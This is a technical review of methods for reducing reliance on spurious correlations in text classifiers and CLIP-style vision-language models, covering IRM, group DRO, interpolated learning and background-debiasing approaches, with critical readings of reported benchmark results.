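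Idrissi and colleagues illustrate how balancing can hurt accuracy with one example, which they admit they picked by hand. In the premise, the narrator examines some coffee cups while "remembering" who brought the coffee. In the hypothesis, the narrator "forgot" who prepared it. The group DRO model relied on "remembering" and correctly answered "contradiction", while the reweighted and subsampled models got it wrong. The hypothesis contains none of the four negation words, so the pair belongs to one of the large groups, where balancing would be expected to reduce accuracy.

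Hill and colleagues provide better evidence by varying the group proportions directly. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. They cite a 2025 study that found the best mix for this dataset has more majority than minority examples. They also found that retraining the last layer without group labels never beat ERM on MultiNLI, which fits their view that such retraining helps only by improving the balance.

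Deep feature reweighting also balances the groups exactly, yet it reached 74.7% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, about 5 points more than group reweighting. Its average accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 82.8% for ERM. It uses the balanced data to train only the last layer, so the rest of BERT still learns from the whole training set. This suggests that balancing mainly harms the earlier layers. The comparison isn't exact, because deep feature reweighting also trains on labelled validation examples.

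The gain may not extend to other shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava found that deep feature reweighting did best on CivilComments but no better than ERM on natural language inference, which they judged mainly by HANS. They argue that a new last layer can't correct for grammatical patterns spread across three labels. The method that did best on HANS, PoE-IPW-Group, reached only 64.7% on CivilComments. Korakakis and colleagues, however, found that deep feature reweighting beat ERM on HANS, 72.3% to 62.4%. The two studies may have balanced different groups.

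### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO and group balancing require someone to identify the shortcut and label it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires only training data from several environments in which the shortcut has different strengths. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the method. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment $e$ at once:

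$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this too hard to solve directly. Developers therefore use an approximation called IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ produces the classifier's output itself and $w$ is just a number fixed at 1:

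$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient measures how much the loss in an environment would change if all outputs became slightly larger. If it is zero in every environment, making predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any of them. The setting $\lambda$ determines how strongly the method enforces this.

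Suppose a word matches a two-valued label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in another of equal size. A classifier that uses only this word fits the pooled data best by predicting the matching label with 80% probability. This prediction is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, so the gradients are 0.14 and −0.14. Compared with guessing, using the word lowers the summed loss by 0.39, but with $\lambda = 100$ it adds a penalty of 3.8, so the classifier does better by almost ignoring the word. A word that matched the label 80% of the time in both environments would be just as accurate on average and add no penalty.

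IRM rejects features whose relation to the label varies between environments, whether or not they are spurious, and keeps a shortcut that is equally strong in every environment. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRM's main guarantee, that the classifier remains invariant in new environments, covers only linear representations and classifiers and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. Like group DRO, IRM loses its effect on a large network that has memorised the exceptions to the shortcut, because the gradients vanish and so does the penalty.

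### The record of IRM on text before 2026

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results on text as mixed. In the 2021 WILDS benchmark study, whose tasks included text, IRM showed no consistent advantage over ERM. The same year, Dranker, He and Belinkov found that IRM helped little on MultiNLI when they used the genres as environments, but did better when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. An invariant method for training language models (2022) likewise gave clearer benefits in controlled tests of bias removal than on large, varied collections of text.

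IRM probably fails with genres because crowdworkers followed the same procedure for every genre of MultiNLI. If they also negated sentences about equally often in each genre, "never" would be a sign of contradiction in all of them, and IRM would not discourage the classifier from using it.

### Three origins of a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM's success depends on how the shortcut arises. They constructed shortcuts that arise in three different ways, each with two training environments and a test set in which the shortcut is reversed.

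| Origin | Construction | Two training environments | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label generates the shortcut | Insert a word chosen by the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before every "the", "a", "of" and similar words | Word matches the label in 70% and 90% of texts | Never matches |
| A common cause | Let a hidden variable change some of the labels and also choose the inserted word | Word misrepresents the hidden variable in 1% and 10% of texts | Always misrepresents it |
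| Selection | Insert nothing, but choose texts by whether an existing feature, such as their length, matches the label | Feature matches the label in 70% and 90% of texts | Never matches |

They applied all three to Amazon book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), news articles from AG News (four topics) and film plots from IMDB (thriller or romance). For selection on the book reviews, for example, the existing feature was the star rating, and most of the helpful reviews in the training data were positive.

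A frozen DistilBERT turned each text into 768 numbers, which a linear layer used to classify the text. ERM and IRM trained only this layer, so any difference between them comes from the training objective. The table gives accuracy on the reversed test set, first for ERM and then for IRM.

| Origin | Amazon Books | AG News | IMDB plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
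| Common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points on a test where the shortcut, an inserted word, was always misleading. On held-out data where the shortcut still worked, IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points because it had stopped using the shortcut. Much of the gain comes from the test's design, since a classifier that relied entirely on the inserted word would score close to zero. Shortcuts in real data are rarely so consistently misleading.

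The result for common causes is doubtful. An appendix lists accuracy on the reversed test for several values of $\lambda$ and several amounts of label noise (randomly changed training labels). For common causes, ERM was more accurate than every version of IRM in all 12 combinations of dataset and noise. On AG News with 20% noise, ERM scored 81.4%, compared with 78.3% for the best IRM setting. But the accompanying text describes IRM as consistently better, and the paper doesn't explain why the appendix figures conflict with its main results.

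Grunenwald and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on reversed data, which a developer wouldn't have. This probably matters less for the other two origins, since most values they tried gave similar results there.

IRM is most useful when the core feature is unreliable. With shortcuts generated by the label on Amazon Books, ERM fell from 41.2% without label noise to 6.1% with 25% noise, while IRM stayed at about 67%. On AG News without noise, IRM with the default $\lambda$ of 100 scored 73.3%, below ERM's 80.7%. IRM also needs the shortcut's strength to differ between environments. Otherwise it can't detect the shortcut and does no better than ERM. In many cases a small difference was enough to help, and larger ones tended to help more.

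### Less artificial shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues also used Bias in Bios, a set of about 397,000 short biographies labelled by profession. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual one in 99% of cases in one training set, 80% in another, and none in the test set. Over ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, whose biographies contain fewer clues to profession besides gender. The association between gender and profession is real, but the experiment strengthened its effect by changing 25% of the training labels at random.

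Actor names in film reviews were harder to handle. In 5% of the training reviews, an actor's name was replaced, usually with Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The table shows accuracy on reviews with no inserted name, with the name usually inserted in reviews of the same sentiment, and with the other name.

| Method | No inserted name | Usual name | Opposite name |
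|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the names, but less accurate on ordinary reviews. The classifier became 5 points more accurate on positive reviews when they contained Adam Sandler's name, so IRM had partly reversed the association instead of removing it. With $\lambda = 10$, overall accuracy was slightly higher than with ERM, but most of the sensitivity to names remained.

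The experiments with a frozen DistilBERT do not show what happens when developers fine-tune the whole model, as they usually do. A fine-tuned model could memorise the exceptions and make the penalty vanish, which a linear layer on 768 features can hardly do with tens of thousands of texts. Because the environments were constructed, it is also unclear whether ordinary sources of text, such as different websites or years, differ enough in the strength of their shortcuts and are similar enough in other ways for the method to work.

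A further practical objection is that someone who can build environments with a chosen shortcut strength already knows the shortcut and could balance the groups instead. Grunenwald and colleagues didn't compare IRM with balancing or group DRO, so it isn't clear that IRM is the better choice even in their favourable setting.

### Interpolated learning

Korakakis and colleagues mix examples instead of reweighting them. Their method, interpolated learning, needs neither group labels nor environments for training:

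1. Train a small model with ERM. Treat the training examples it misclassifies as minority examples and the rest as majority examples.
2. For each majority example $x_i$ in a batch, draw a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label.
3. Mix their representations, with $\lambda$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5: $z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\, f(x_j)$.
4. Train the main model on the mixed representations and on the unmixed minority examples, with all labels unchanged.

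The first step resembles Just Train Twice. The mixing should weaken the shortcut's effect. Suppose the last layer is linear, and the shortcut contributes $s$ to the score of the correct label in a majority example and $-s$ in a minority example. In the mixture it contributes $(1-2\lambda)s$, which averages half of $s$ and is never negative because $\lambda$ is at most 0.5. A core feature that contributes the same amount to both examples keeps its full effect, so the model has to rely more on core features to fit the majority examples. If $\lambda$ could exceed 0.5, the shortcut would sometimes lower the correct label's score, and accuracy did drop sharply when Korakakis and colleagues drew $\lambda$ from between 0 and 1.

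With BERT, the method raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 75.6%, compared with 72.5% for group DRO, while accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples hardly changed. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.9%, compared with 69.5% for group DRO. Mixup, an older method that mixes random pairs of examples, reached 69.3% on HANS and 66.9% on CivilComments, so the choice of pairs matters. Training with the newer method took five hours on MultiNLI, compared with four for ERM and eight for Just Train Twice.

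The HANS scores measure reliance on word overlap, so they can't be compared with group DRO's 78% on the negation groups, which Korakakis and colleagues didn't test. Their ERM baseline on CivilComments is also unusually low, with an average accuracy of 85.2%, compared with about 92% in other studies. A classifier that labels every comment "not toxic" would be right on 88.7% of the training set.

The results of a test with wrong labels are even harder to accept. After Korakakis and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training labels, ERM's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, while interpolated learning reached 64.8%. On CivilComments, ERM's average accuracy fell to 44.3%, worse than random guessing between two labels. So few wrong labels shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so something else probably went wrong in these runs.

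They also claim that interpolated learning makes shortcuts harder to recover from the model's representations. On their measure, where higher values mean easier recovery, word overlap scored 2.7 with interpolated learning and 2.9 with ERM, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Several competing methods made shortcuts easier to recover, with values of up to 4.5.

The gains continued with larger models. T5-3B improved from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS.

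## Can pretrained vision-language models be made robust cheaply?

Developers can make a vision-language model such as CLIP much more robust with little training if they have labelled images for the task. Training a few thousand weights on top of a frozen large CLIP model raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86–91%. Methods that use no labelled images help less, and their results vary a lot between models.

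### Where the background enters

CLIP picks the class whose caption best matches the picture. Let $z$ be the picture's embedding (its vector), and $t_w$ and $t_l$ the embeddings of the waterbird and landbird captions, scaled to length 1. CLIP answers "waterbird" if $z \cdot (t_w - t_l)$ is positive. If the picture's embedding is roughly the sum of a bird part and a background part, this becomes

$$v_{\text{bird}} \cdot (t_w - t_l) \;+\; v_{\text{background}} \cdot (t_w - t_l) \;>\; 0$$

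The background affects the comparison whenever the second term isn't zero. A developer can try to remove that term by changing the captions, the picture or its embedding, or can replace the captions with a trained classifier.

Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, looked at the second term by masking the bird, or the hair in CelebA, and giving CLIP only the rest of the picture. In a sample of 1,500 pictures, the more the rest favoured one caption, the more the whole picture tended to favour it too. (As in ImageNet-9, the hole leaves a silhouette.)

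### Does it help to tell the model about the background?

In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest remedy, mentioning the spurious attribute in the prompt. The table gives CLIP's worst-group accuracy.

| Prompt | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the label | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| Asks for the label and says to ignore the spurious attribute | 61.4% | 86.7% |
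| Asks for the label and the spurious attribute together | 57.4% | 78.5% |
| Asks only for the spurious attribute | 90.6% | 95.0% |

Neither way of describing the background made much difference on Waterbirds. Setlur and colleagues report that prompts telling the model to ignore the attribute also make little difference, but on CelebA such prompts gained 9 points. CLIP's text encoder probably doesn't follow such an instruction as a person would. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that these encoders behave much like models that add up the meanings of single words. If so, adding a phrase to both captions shifts $t_w$ and $t_l$ by about the same amount, so their difference hardly changes.

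The last row shows that CLIP recognises the background well even when it gets the bird wrong. Setlur and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of CLIP's training, in which each caption names either the object or the spurious attribute. Since most waterbirds are on water, "waterbird" and "water" appear with nearly the same pictures, and the best text encoder gives them the same embedding, so CLIP ends up classifying the bird by its background. Under this simplified model, when the core feature is noisy, CLIP does worse than guessing on the worst group, even with unlimited data. Captions that name both the bird and the water might help separate the two, but the simplified model excludes them, and Wang and colleagues found little benefit from such captions in their experiment with coloured backgrounds.

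*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the caption wording separately for each picture, without naming the shortcut. It inserts the class names into 80 caption templates and measures how similar the picture is to each caption. It then classifies the picture using the template with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores. Averaged over five models, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 36.7% to 44.9%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. A template picked at random reached 40.1%, so about two fifths of the gain came from dropping the default wording. With CLIP's ResNet-50, random templates did better than the selected ones (45.8% against 41.3%).

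It isn't clear why a large difference would indicate a good template. With two classes, it only shows how strongly the model prefers one of them, and the background can cause a strong preference as easily as the bird can. Ye and colleagues argue that a biased template gives the two classes similar scores, but their proof assumes that a biased model gives the correct class a probability near zero, which would put the scores far apart. Their better evidence is that on CelebA, templates with larger differences tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models.

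### Shifting the picture's embedding

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, keep the class captions and move the pictures' embeddings instead:

1. Embed a caption for each background $a$, such as "a photo with a water background", and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction $v_a$.
2. Average $z \cdot v_a$ over all pictures with that background. This gives a distance $\lambda_a$.
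3. Replace each picture's embedding $z$ with $z - \lambda_a v_a$.
4. Compare the new embedding with the class captions as usual.

The comparison between the two birds then becomes

$$(z - \lambda_a v_a)\cdot(t_w - t_l) \;=\; z\cdot(t_w - t_l) \;-\; \lambda_a\, v_a\cdot(t_w - t_l)$$

The last term is the same for every picture with background $a$, so the method is equivalent to using one threshold for pictures with water backgrounds and another for pictures with land backgrounds. It can correct the average effect of each background, but it can't help CLIP tell apart two birds on the same background.

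An older method, RoboShot, completely removes the background direction from each embedding. Lu and colleagues calculate that, in a simple model, this works better only if the direction is almost exactly right.

Applying the correct shift requires knowing each picture's background. Lu and colleagues tested the method with the true backgrounds and with the ones CLIP predicted. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

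| CLIP model | No shift | True backgrounds | Guessed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

When CLIP guesses the background wrong, the shift moves the image's embedding in the wrong direction. For example, if CLIP takes a duck in a forest to be on water, the shift lowers the "waterbird" score when it should raise it. Lu and colleagues suspect instead that the ResNet-50 results are weak because the direction computed from text doesn't match the one in the image embeddings.

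When Ye and colleagues retested the version with guessed backgrounds, it reached only 39.1% with ViT-L/14. Its average over five models was 38.4%, barely above the 36.7% without it, and one model fell from 37.2% to 21.0%. Lu and colleagues improved the guesses by training a small network to recognise backgrounds from just 1,000 labelled pictures. With ViT-B/32, this nearly matched the result for true backgrounds.

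Several papers from 2026 also adjust how pictures are compared with captions. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* rescales the similarities using small reference sets for each group, but leaves sensitivity to those sets and to the prompts for future work. *BiPrompt* corrects both the image and the text side. *Improving Foundation Model Group Robustness with Auxiliary Sentence Embeddings*, by Lyu, Liu and colleagues, uses a second language model to enrich the captions' embeddings. All three report better results than earlier methods.

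### Training a small classifier on frozen features

If class labels are available but group labels are missing, CLIP can supply the group labels by predicting each image's background. Setlur and colleagues did this for the training images, then trained a linear layer on CLIP's frozen features with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.1%, compared with 70.7% for a linear layer trained with ERM and 93.2% for group DRO with the true groups.

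Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, use such guesses for prompt tuning, which replaces the words before the class name with vectors learned from data. Each picture in group $g$ has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big]$$

where $N_g$ is the size of the group and $\bar p_g$ the average probability that the model gives to the correct class there. With $\eta = 0$ this is group reweighting, and a larger $\eta$ favours groups on which the model does badly, as group DRO does. (A further step balances the classes.) With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 58.4% for ordinary prompt tuning and 87.4% for group DRO with true group labels. CLIP's background guesses were right for only 72.0% of the pictures in the worst group, so the method seems to tolerate a fair number of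 wrong labels.

Both methods need someone to name the shortcut. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by looking for the mistakes of a biased classifier, as Just Train Twice does. It uses the class captions to make that classifier more biased.

The first step, project, removes from each picture's features whatever lies along the embeddings of the class names. If the rows of $Z$ are these embeddings, the projection is

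$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$$

A linear classifier trained on $\Pi x$ lacks some of the information about the bird, so it should rely more on the background. Zhu and colleagues prove for linear regression that the spurious feature gains weight if it is positively correlated with what the projection removed, after controlling for the remaining features. The classifier might not rely more on the background if the class captions also describe it, as in Setlur and colleagues' model, because the projection would then remove the background too. On Waterbirds, the classifier misclassified 80.4% of the worst group, and 44.3% of its mistakes were in that group. For Just Train Twice, the figures were 78.6% and 24.1%.

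The second step, probe, splits each class into the pictures that the biased classifier got right and those it got wrong. A new linear classifier learns to predict which of the four resulting groups a picture belongs to. Training adds $\tau \ln \hat\beta_g$ to each group's score, where $\hat\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is close to 1. For a group with 1% of the data, this offset is about −4.6, so the classifier has to learn a score that much higher to compensate. Removing the offset at test time leaves the higher score, which helps the rare groups.

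The third step, aggregate, adds up the weights of the two groups in each class. The result is an ordinary classifier with one set of weights per class.

The third step is better understood as a convenient approximation, although Zhu and colleagues present a proof that this classifier has the lowest possible average error over the groups. Reaching the lowest error requires adding the groups' probabilities, each divided by the group's share. The third step adds the groups' scores instead, which amounts to multiplying those values. Suppose these values are 0.9 and 0.01 for the two waterbird groups, and 0.3 and 0.3 for the two landbird groups. Adding them favours "waterbird" (0.91 against 0.60), but multiplying them favours "landbird" (0.009 against 0.09).

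The method still works well, with worst-group accuracy of 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA using ResNet-50, and 87.2% and 90.4% using ViT-L/14. The paper reports a 7.4-point gain over the best earlier method on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, but another method in the same table reached 83.7%, 0.6 points lower.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 7.9% | 11.9% |
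| Projection without the offset | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| Offset without the projection | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Both | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Offset with true group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% |

The offset accounts for most of the gain on Waterbirds, while the projection matters more on CelebA. The final classifier has 4,096 trainable weights, which is 0.016% of the 25.6 million parameters the paper lists for ResNet-50. The abstract gives the share as less than 0.01%, which would be correct for a larger model. Like Just Train Twice, the method still needs group labels in the validation set to choose its settings.

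### Teaching the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas retrain the image encoder itself, relying on the idea that an embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. To test this, they made 300,000 pictures by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then compared each picture's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of the object alone and the background alone. With the ViT-B/16 architecture, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels. The embeddings of vision-language models lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated pictures have fairly similar embeddings, which may account for part of the difference.

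Their method has two phases. In the first, they paste each bird onto $K$ random backgrounds and average the embeddings from a frozen copy of the encoder:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k \;\approx\; v_{\text{bird}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the same average background for every bird, so it no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The second phase trains the encoder to give the bird this averaged embedding on any background. The encoder is then frozen, and a linear classifier is fitted to the Waterbirds training set.

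The table gives CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of that training set.

| Encoder | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Trained with class labels on the same pasted pictures | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Trained with the two-phase method | 92.1% | 91.8% |

SigLIP 2 reached 92.7% in the 100% setting. Zaazou and Thomas describe this as robustness without any minority examples in training, which is true only of the final linear classifier. The encoder had already trained on about 5,000 birds from CUB, pasted onto random backgrounds from Places365. These pictures include many waterbirds on land and come from the same two collections as Waterbirds. The second row shows that such pictures alone account for 47 of the 67 points gained in the 100% setting. The other 20 points come from the method, which didn't use class labels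 in this stage.

The new encoder performs worse without the final classifier. With captions alone, worst-group accuracy was 72.1% for CLIP and 59.1% for SigLIP 2, up from about 51% for both.

The method needs birds cut out of their pictures, by hand or by a program. Using 50 birds on enough different backgrounds came within 3% of the full result. Cutting the birds out with rough boxes instead of outlines lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. The method isn't suited to CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the face, and it makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates the cutting and pasting with a detector and a generative model that fills the holes left by cutting, then trains a classifier on the new pictures.

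### Finding the object or the shortcut first

Wu and Cai edit the image at test time, without any training. The user has to name the object, here a bird, but doesn't need to identify the shortcut. A detector finds the bird and a segmentation model outlines it. Their program then alters the background until it is equally similar to both class captions, puts the bird back, and gives the result to CLIP.

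With ViT-L/14, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 71.6%. Blacking out the background instead gave only 56.5%, perhaps because an empty background also favours one of the captions. With two smaller models, the method raised worst-group accuracy by about 10 points, to 36.4% and 50.2%, but lowered average accuracy by 5 and 8 points. A background that is neutral on its own may still affect the answer once the bird is added back, because the encoder processes both together.

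This approach fails if the developer can't say which part of the picture matters. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for the shortcut in models fine-tuned on a small dataset. It divides labelled validation pictures into regions and groups similar regions into clusters, such as "flower". A cluster is suspect if, when the model makes a mistake, the region that most resembles the wrong answer often comes from that cluster. *RAVL* ranks the suspect clusters by how much accuracy changes when the feature is present.

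To test the search, Varma and colleagues created 620 datasets with a planted shortcut, such as a red rectangle that appears with one digit. They fine-tuned several models on them and kept the 654 cases in which the model had clearly learned the shortcut. On average, 61.8% of the ten top-ranked regions showed the planted feature. Varma and colleagues report this as a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, but that baseline is a random ranking, which scored 21.2%. For the strongest shortcuts, the search reached 91.1%, against 42.0% for the best competing method. All methods received the correct boxes around the regions, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

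The search found that the ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 model was 48 points more accurate on fast food restaurants when a shop sign was visible, though a sign may also be legitimate evidence.

Varma and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, pushing the suspect regions away from the class name and pulling the other regions towards it. Removing a shortcut seems to be harder than finding one. Even in the 106 cases where the search had worked best, worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 31.0% for standard fine-tuning and 37.7% for fine-tuning with rare examples repeated. The "8.2%" improvement in the abstract is the relative gain over 37.7%, or about 3 percentage points.

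### What each method needs

The last column compares methods that train on class labels with ordinary training, and other methods with the same model before the change. All results are for large CLIP models except those from Zaazou and Thomas, who used the smaller ViT-B/16.

| Method | Name of the shortcut | Labelled images | Outlines or regions | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a template (Ye and colleagues) | No | None | No | 27.6% → 47.8% |
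| Shift, guessed backgrounds (Lu and colleagues) | Yes | None | No | 31.9% → 61.6% |
| Shift, true backgrounds (Lu and colleagues) | Yes | Background labels | No | 31.9% → 78.8% |
| Neutral background (Wu and Cai) | No | None | Yes | 45.3% → 71.6% |
| Guessed groups with group DRO (Setlur and colleagues) | Yes | Class labels | No | 70.7% → 91.1% |
| Prompt tuning (Jiang and colleagues) | Yes | Class labels | No | 58.4% → 86.5% |
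| Project, probe, aggregate (Zhu and colleagues) | No | Class labels, group labels for validation | No | 65.9% → 87.2% |
| Retrained encoder (Zaazou and Thomas) | Yes | Class labels | Yes | 61.6% → 92.1% |
| Region search (Varma and colleagues) | No | Class labels | Yes | – |

Small differences in this column mean little, because the papers report very different baselines. For unmodified ViT-L/14, Zhu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 26.5% on Waterbirds, while Setlur and colleagues report 59.4%. Different captions probably explain part of this gap, since Ye and colleagues raised the same model from 27.6% to 39.6% with a random template alone.

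Naming the shortcut takes almost no effort when it is the background, and it can also replace expert annotation. Chest drains are a known shortcut for diagnosing a collapsed lung, and Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, mark them in 2,400 X-rays. Group DRO on the resulting groups raised worst-group accuracy from 51.8% to 68.6%, though the marks contain errors and were used to define the test groups. Correcting for the drains leaves any other shortcut in place. As Sarridis and colleagues note, a zero-shot classifier has to be robust to every shortcut in a picture at once, and each additional two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups.

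## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to harder conditions?

Only some gains carry over. On a wider range of datasets, group-robust methods help with some kinds of imbalance but not others. With very few minority examples, classifiers trained with these methods often misclassify most of a group. A method that corrects one shortcut can also make a classifier rely more on another.

### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

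Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of its time in *Change is Hard*, training more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. The datasets include photographs, online comments, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds.

Training data can differ from test data in at least four ways, and a dataset can have several of them at once. The first is a spurious correlation in the training data. The second is attribute imbalance, where some values of an attribute are rare in training, and the third is class imbalance, where some labels are rare. The fourth is attribute generalisation, where the test data contains attribute values that never appeared in training, such as a new type of background.

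The table gives worst-group accuracy on eight of the datasets. This setting had no group labels, even for validation, so methods that need groups treated each class as a group.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting | Best of 17 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Correlation, attribute, class | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Correlation, class | 57.6% | 68.3% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
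| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Correlation | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Attribute, class | 41.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| ImageNet backgrounds | Unseen attributes | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 78.2% |
| Living17 (animals) | Unseen attributes | 27.7% | 31.1% | 26.3% | 33.1% |

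Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but hardly at all with attribute imbalance or attribute generalization. The largest gains are on datasets with imbalanced classes. On MetaShift, where the only shift is a spurious correlation, the best of 17 methods gained 3 points, and that figure is biased upward because the best method was picked after the results were known.

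The finding on attribute imbalance depends on group labels being unavailable. On MultiNLI, group DRO did slightly worse than ERM here, but it had gained about 10 points when Idrissi and colleagues gave it the real groups. Class labels alone don't show that a few sentences contain "never".

A further experiment balanced the training of either the final layer or the earlier layers. Balancing the final layer improved on ERM by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance, but did not improve on it for attribute imbalance. Balancing the earlier layers never gained more than 1.1 points. These results support last-layer retraining for spurious correlations, the problem it was designed for, but also suggest that features from ordinary training aren't always good enough.

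Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to decide, without group labels, when to stop training. On six datasets, stopping at the highest worst-class validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. The 1.8-point loss looks much smaller than the losses Idrissi and colleagues found when they selected models by average accuracy.

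However, the advantage comes mostly from datasets with unequal classes. The two rules lose 0.4 and 30.9 points on CheXpert, but 1.5 and 1.9 on MetaShift. Worst-class accuracy can also miss a background shortcut entirely. If the validation set had the same skew as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background would get about 95% of each class right.

Finally, they found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and the two groups are the sick and the healthy. One classifier detects 60% of cases and raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy patients, so its worst-group accuracy is 60% and its precision is 61%. Another detects 90% of cases but raises a false alarm for 15% of healthy patients, so its worst-group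 accuracy is 85% but its precision is only 24%. A hospital may still prefer the second classifier, but worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show the drop in precision.

### Waterbirds as evidence

Across all 12 datasets, deep feature reweighting had the highest mean worst-group accuracy, at 66.2%, compared with 59.9% for ERM. It ranks first because of Waterbirds, where it beat the next method by 11.5 points, and would rank third without that dataset. Its lead on Waterbirds probably comes from the balanced validation set, which breaks the link between bird and background even when only the classes are balanced. Natural photographs rarely come with such a set, and Hill and colleagues point out that Waterbirds is the only one of the four standard benchmarks whose held-out data differ from the training data in this way.

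The pasted pictures also make the problem unusually simple, because the background is linked to the label but not to the bird's pose or the light on its feathers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that bird and background contribute almost separately to a network's score, which suits a method that only changes the last layer. In the natural photographs of CounterAnimal, removing the background closed only part of CLIP's accuracy gap.

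Hill and colleagues followed standard practice and left the known labelling errors uncorrected. These errors can matter a great deal in a training group of 56 pictures, where one wrong label is 1.8% of the group. Group reweighting gives that label 62 times the weight of a wrong label among landbirds on land.

Some of a method's gain on Waterbirds may come from correcting for class imbalance rather than reducing reliance on backgrounds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes the landbird majority as a second shortcut, since always answering "landbird" is right for about 78% of the pictures. In its experiments, networks learned this shortcut early, although their final predictions followed the background more closely.

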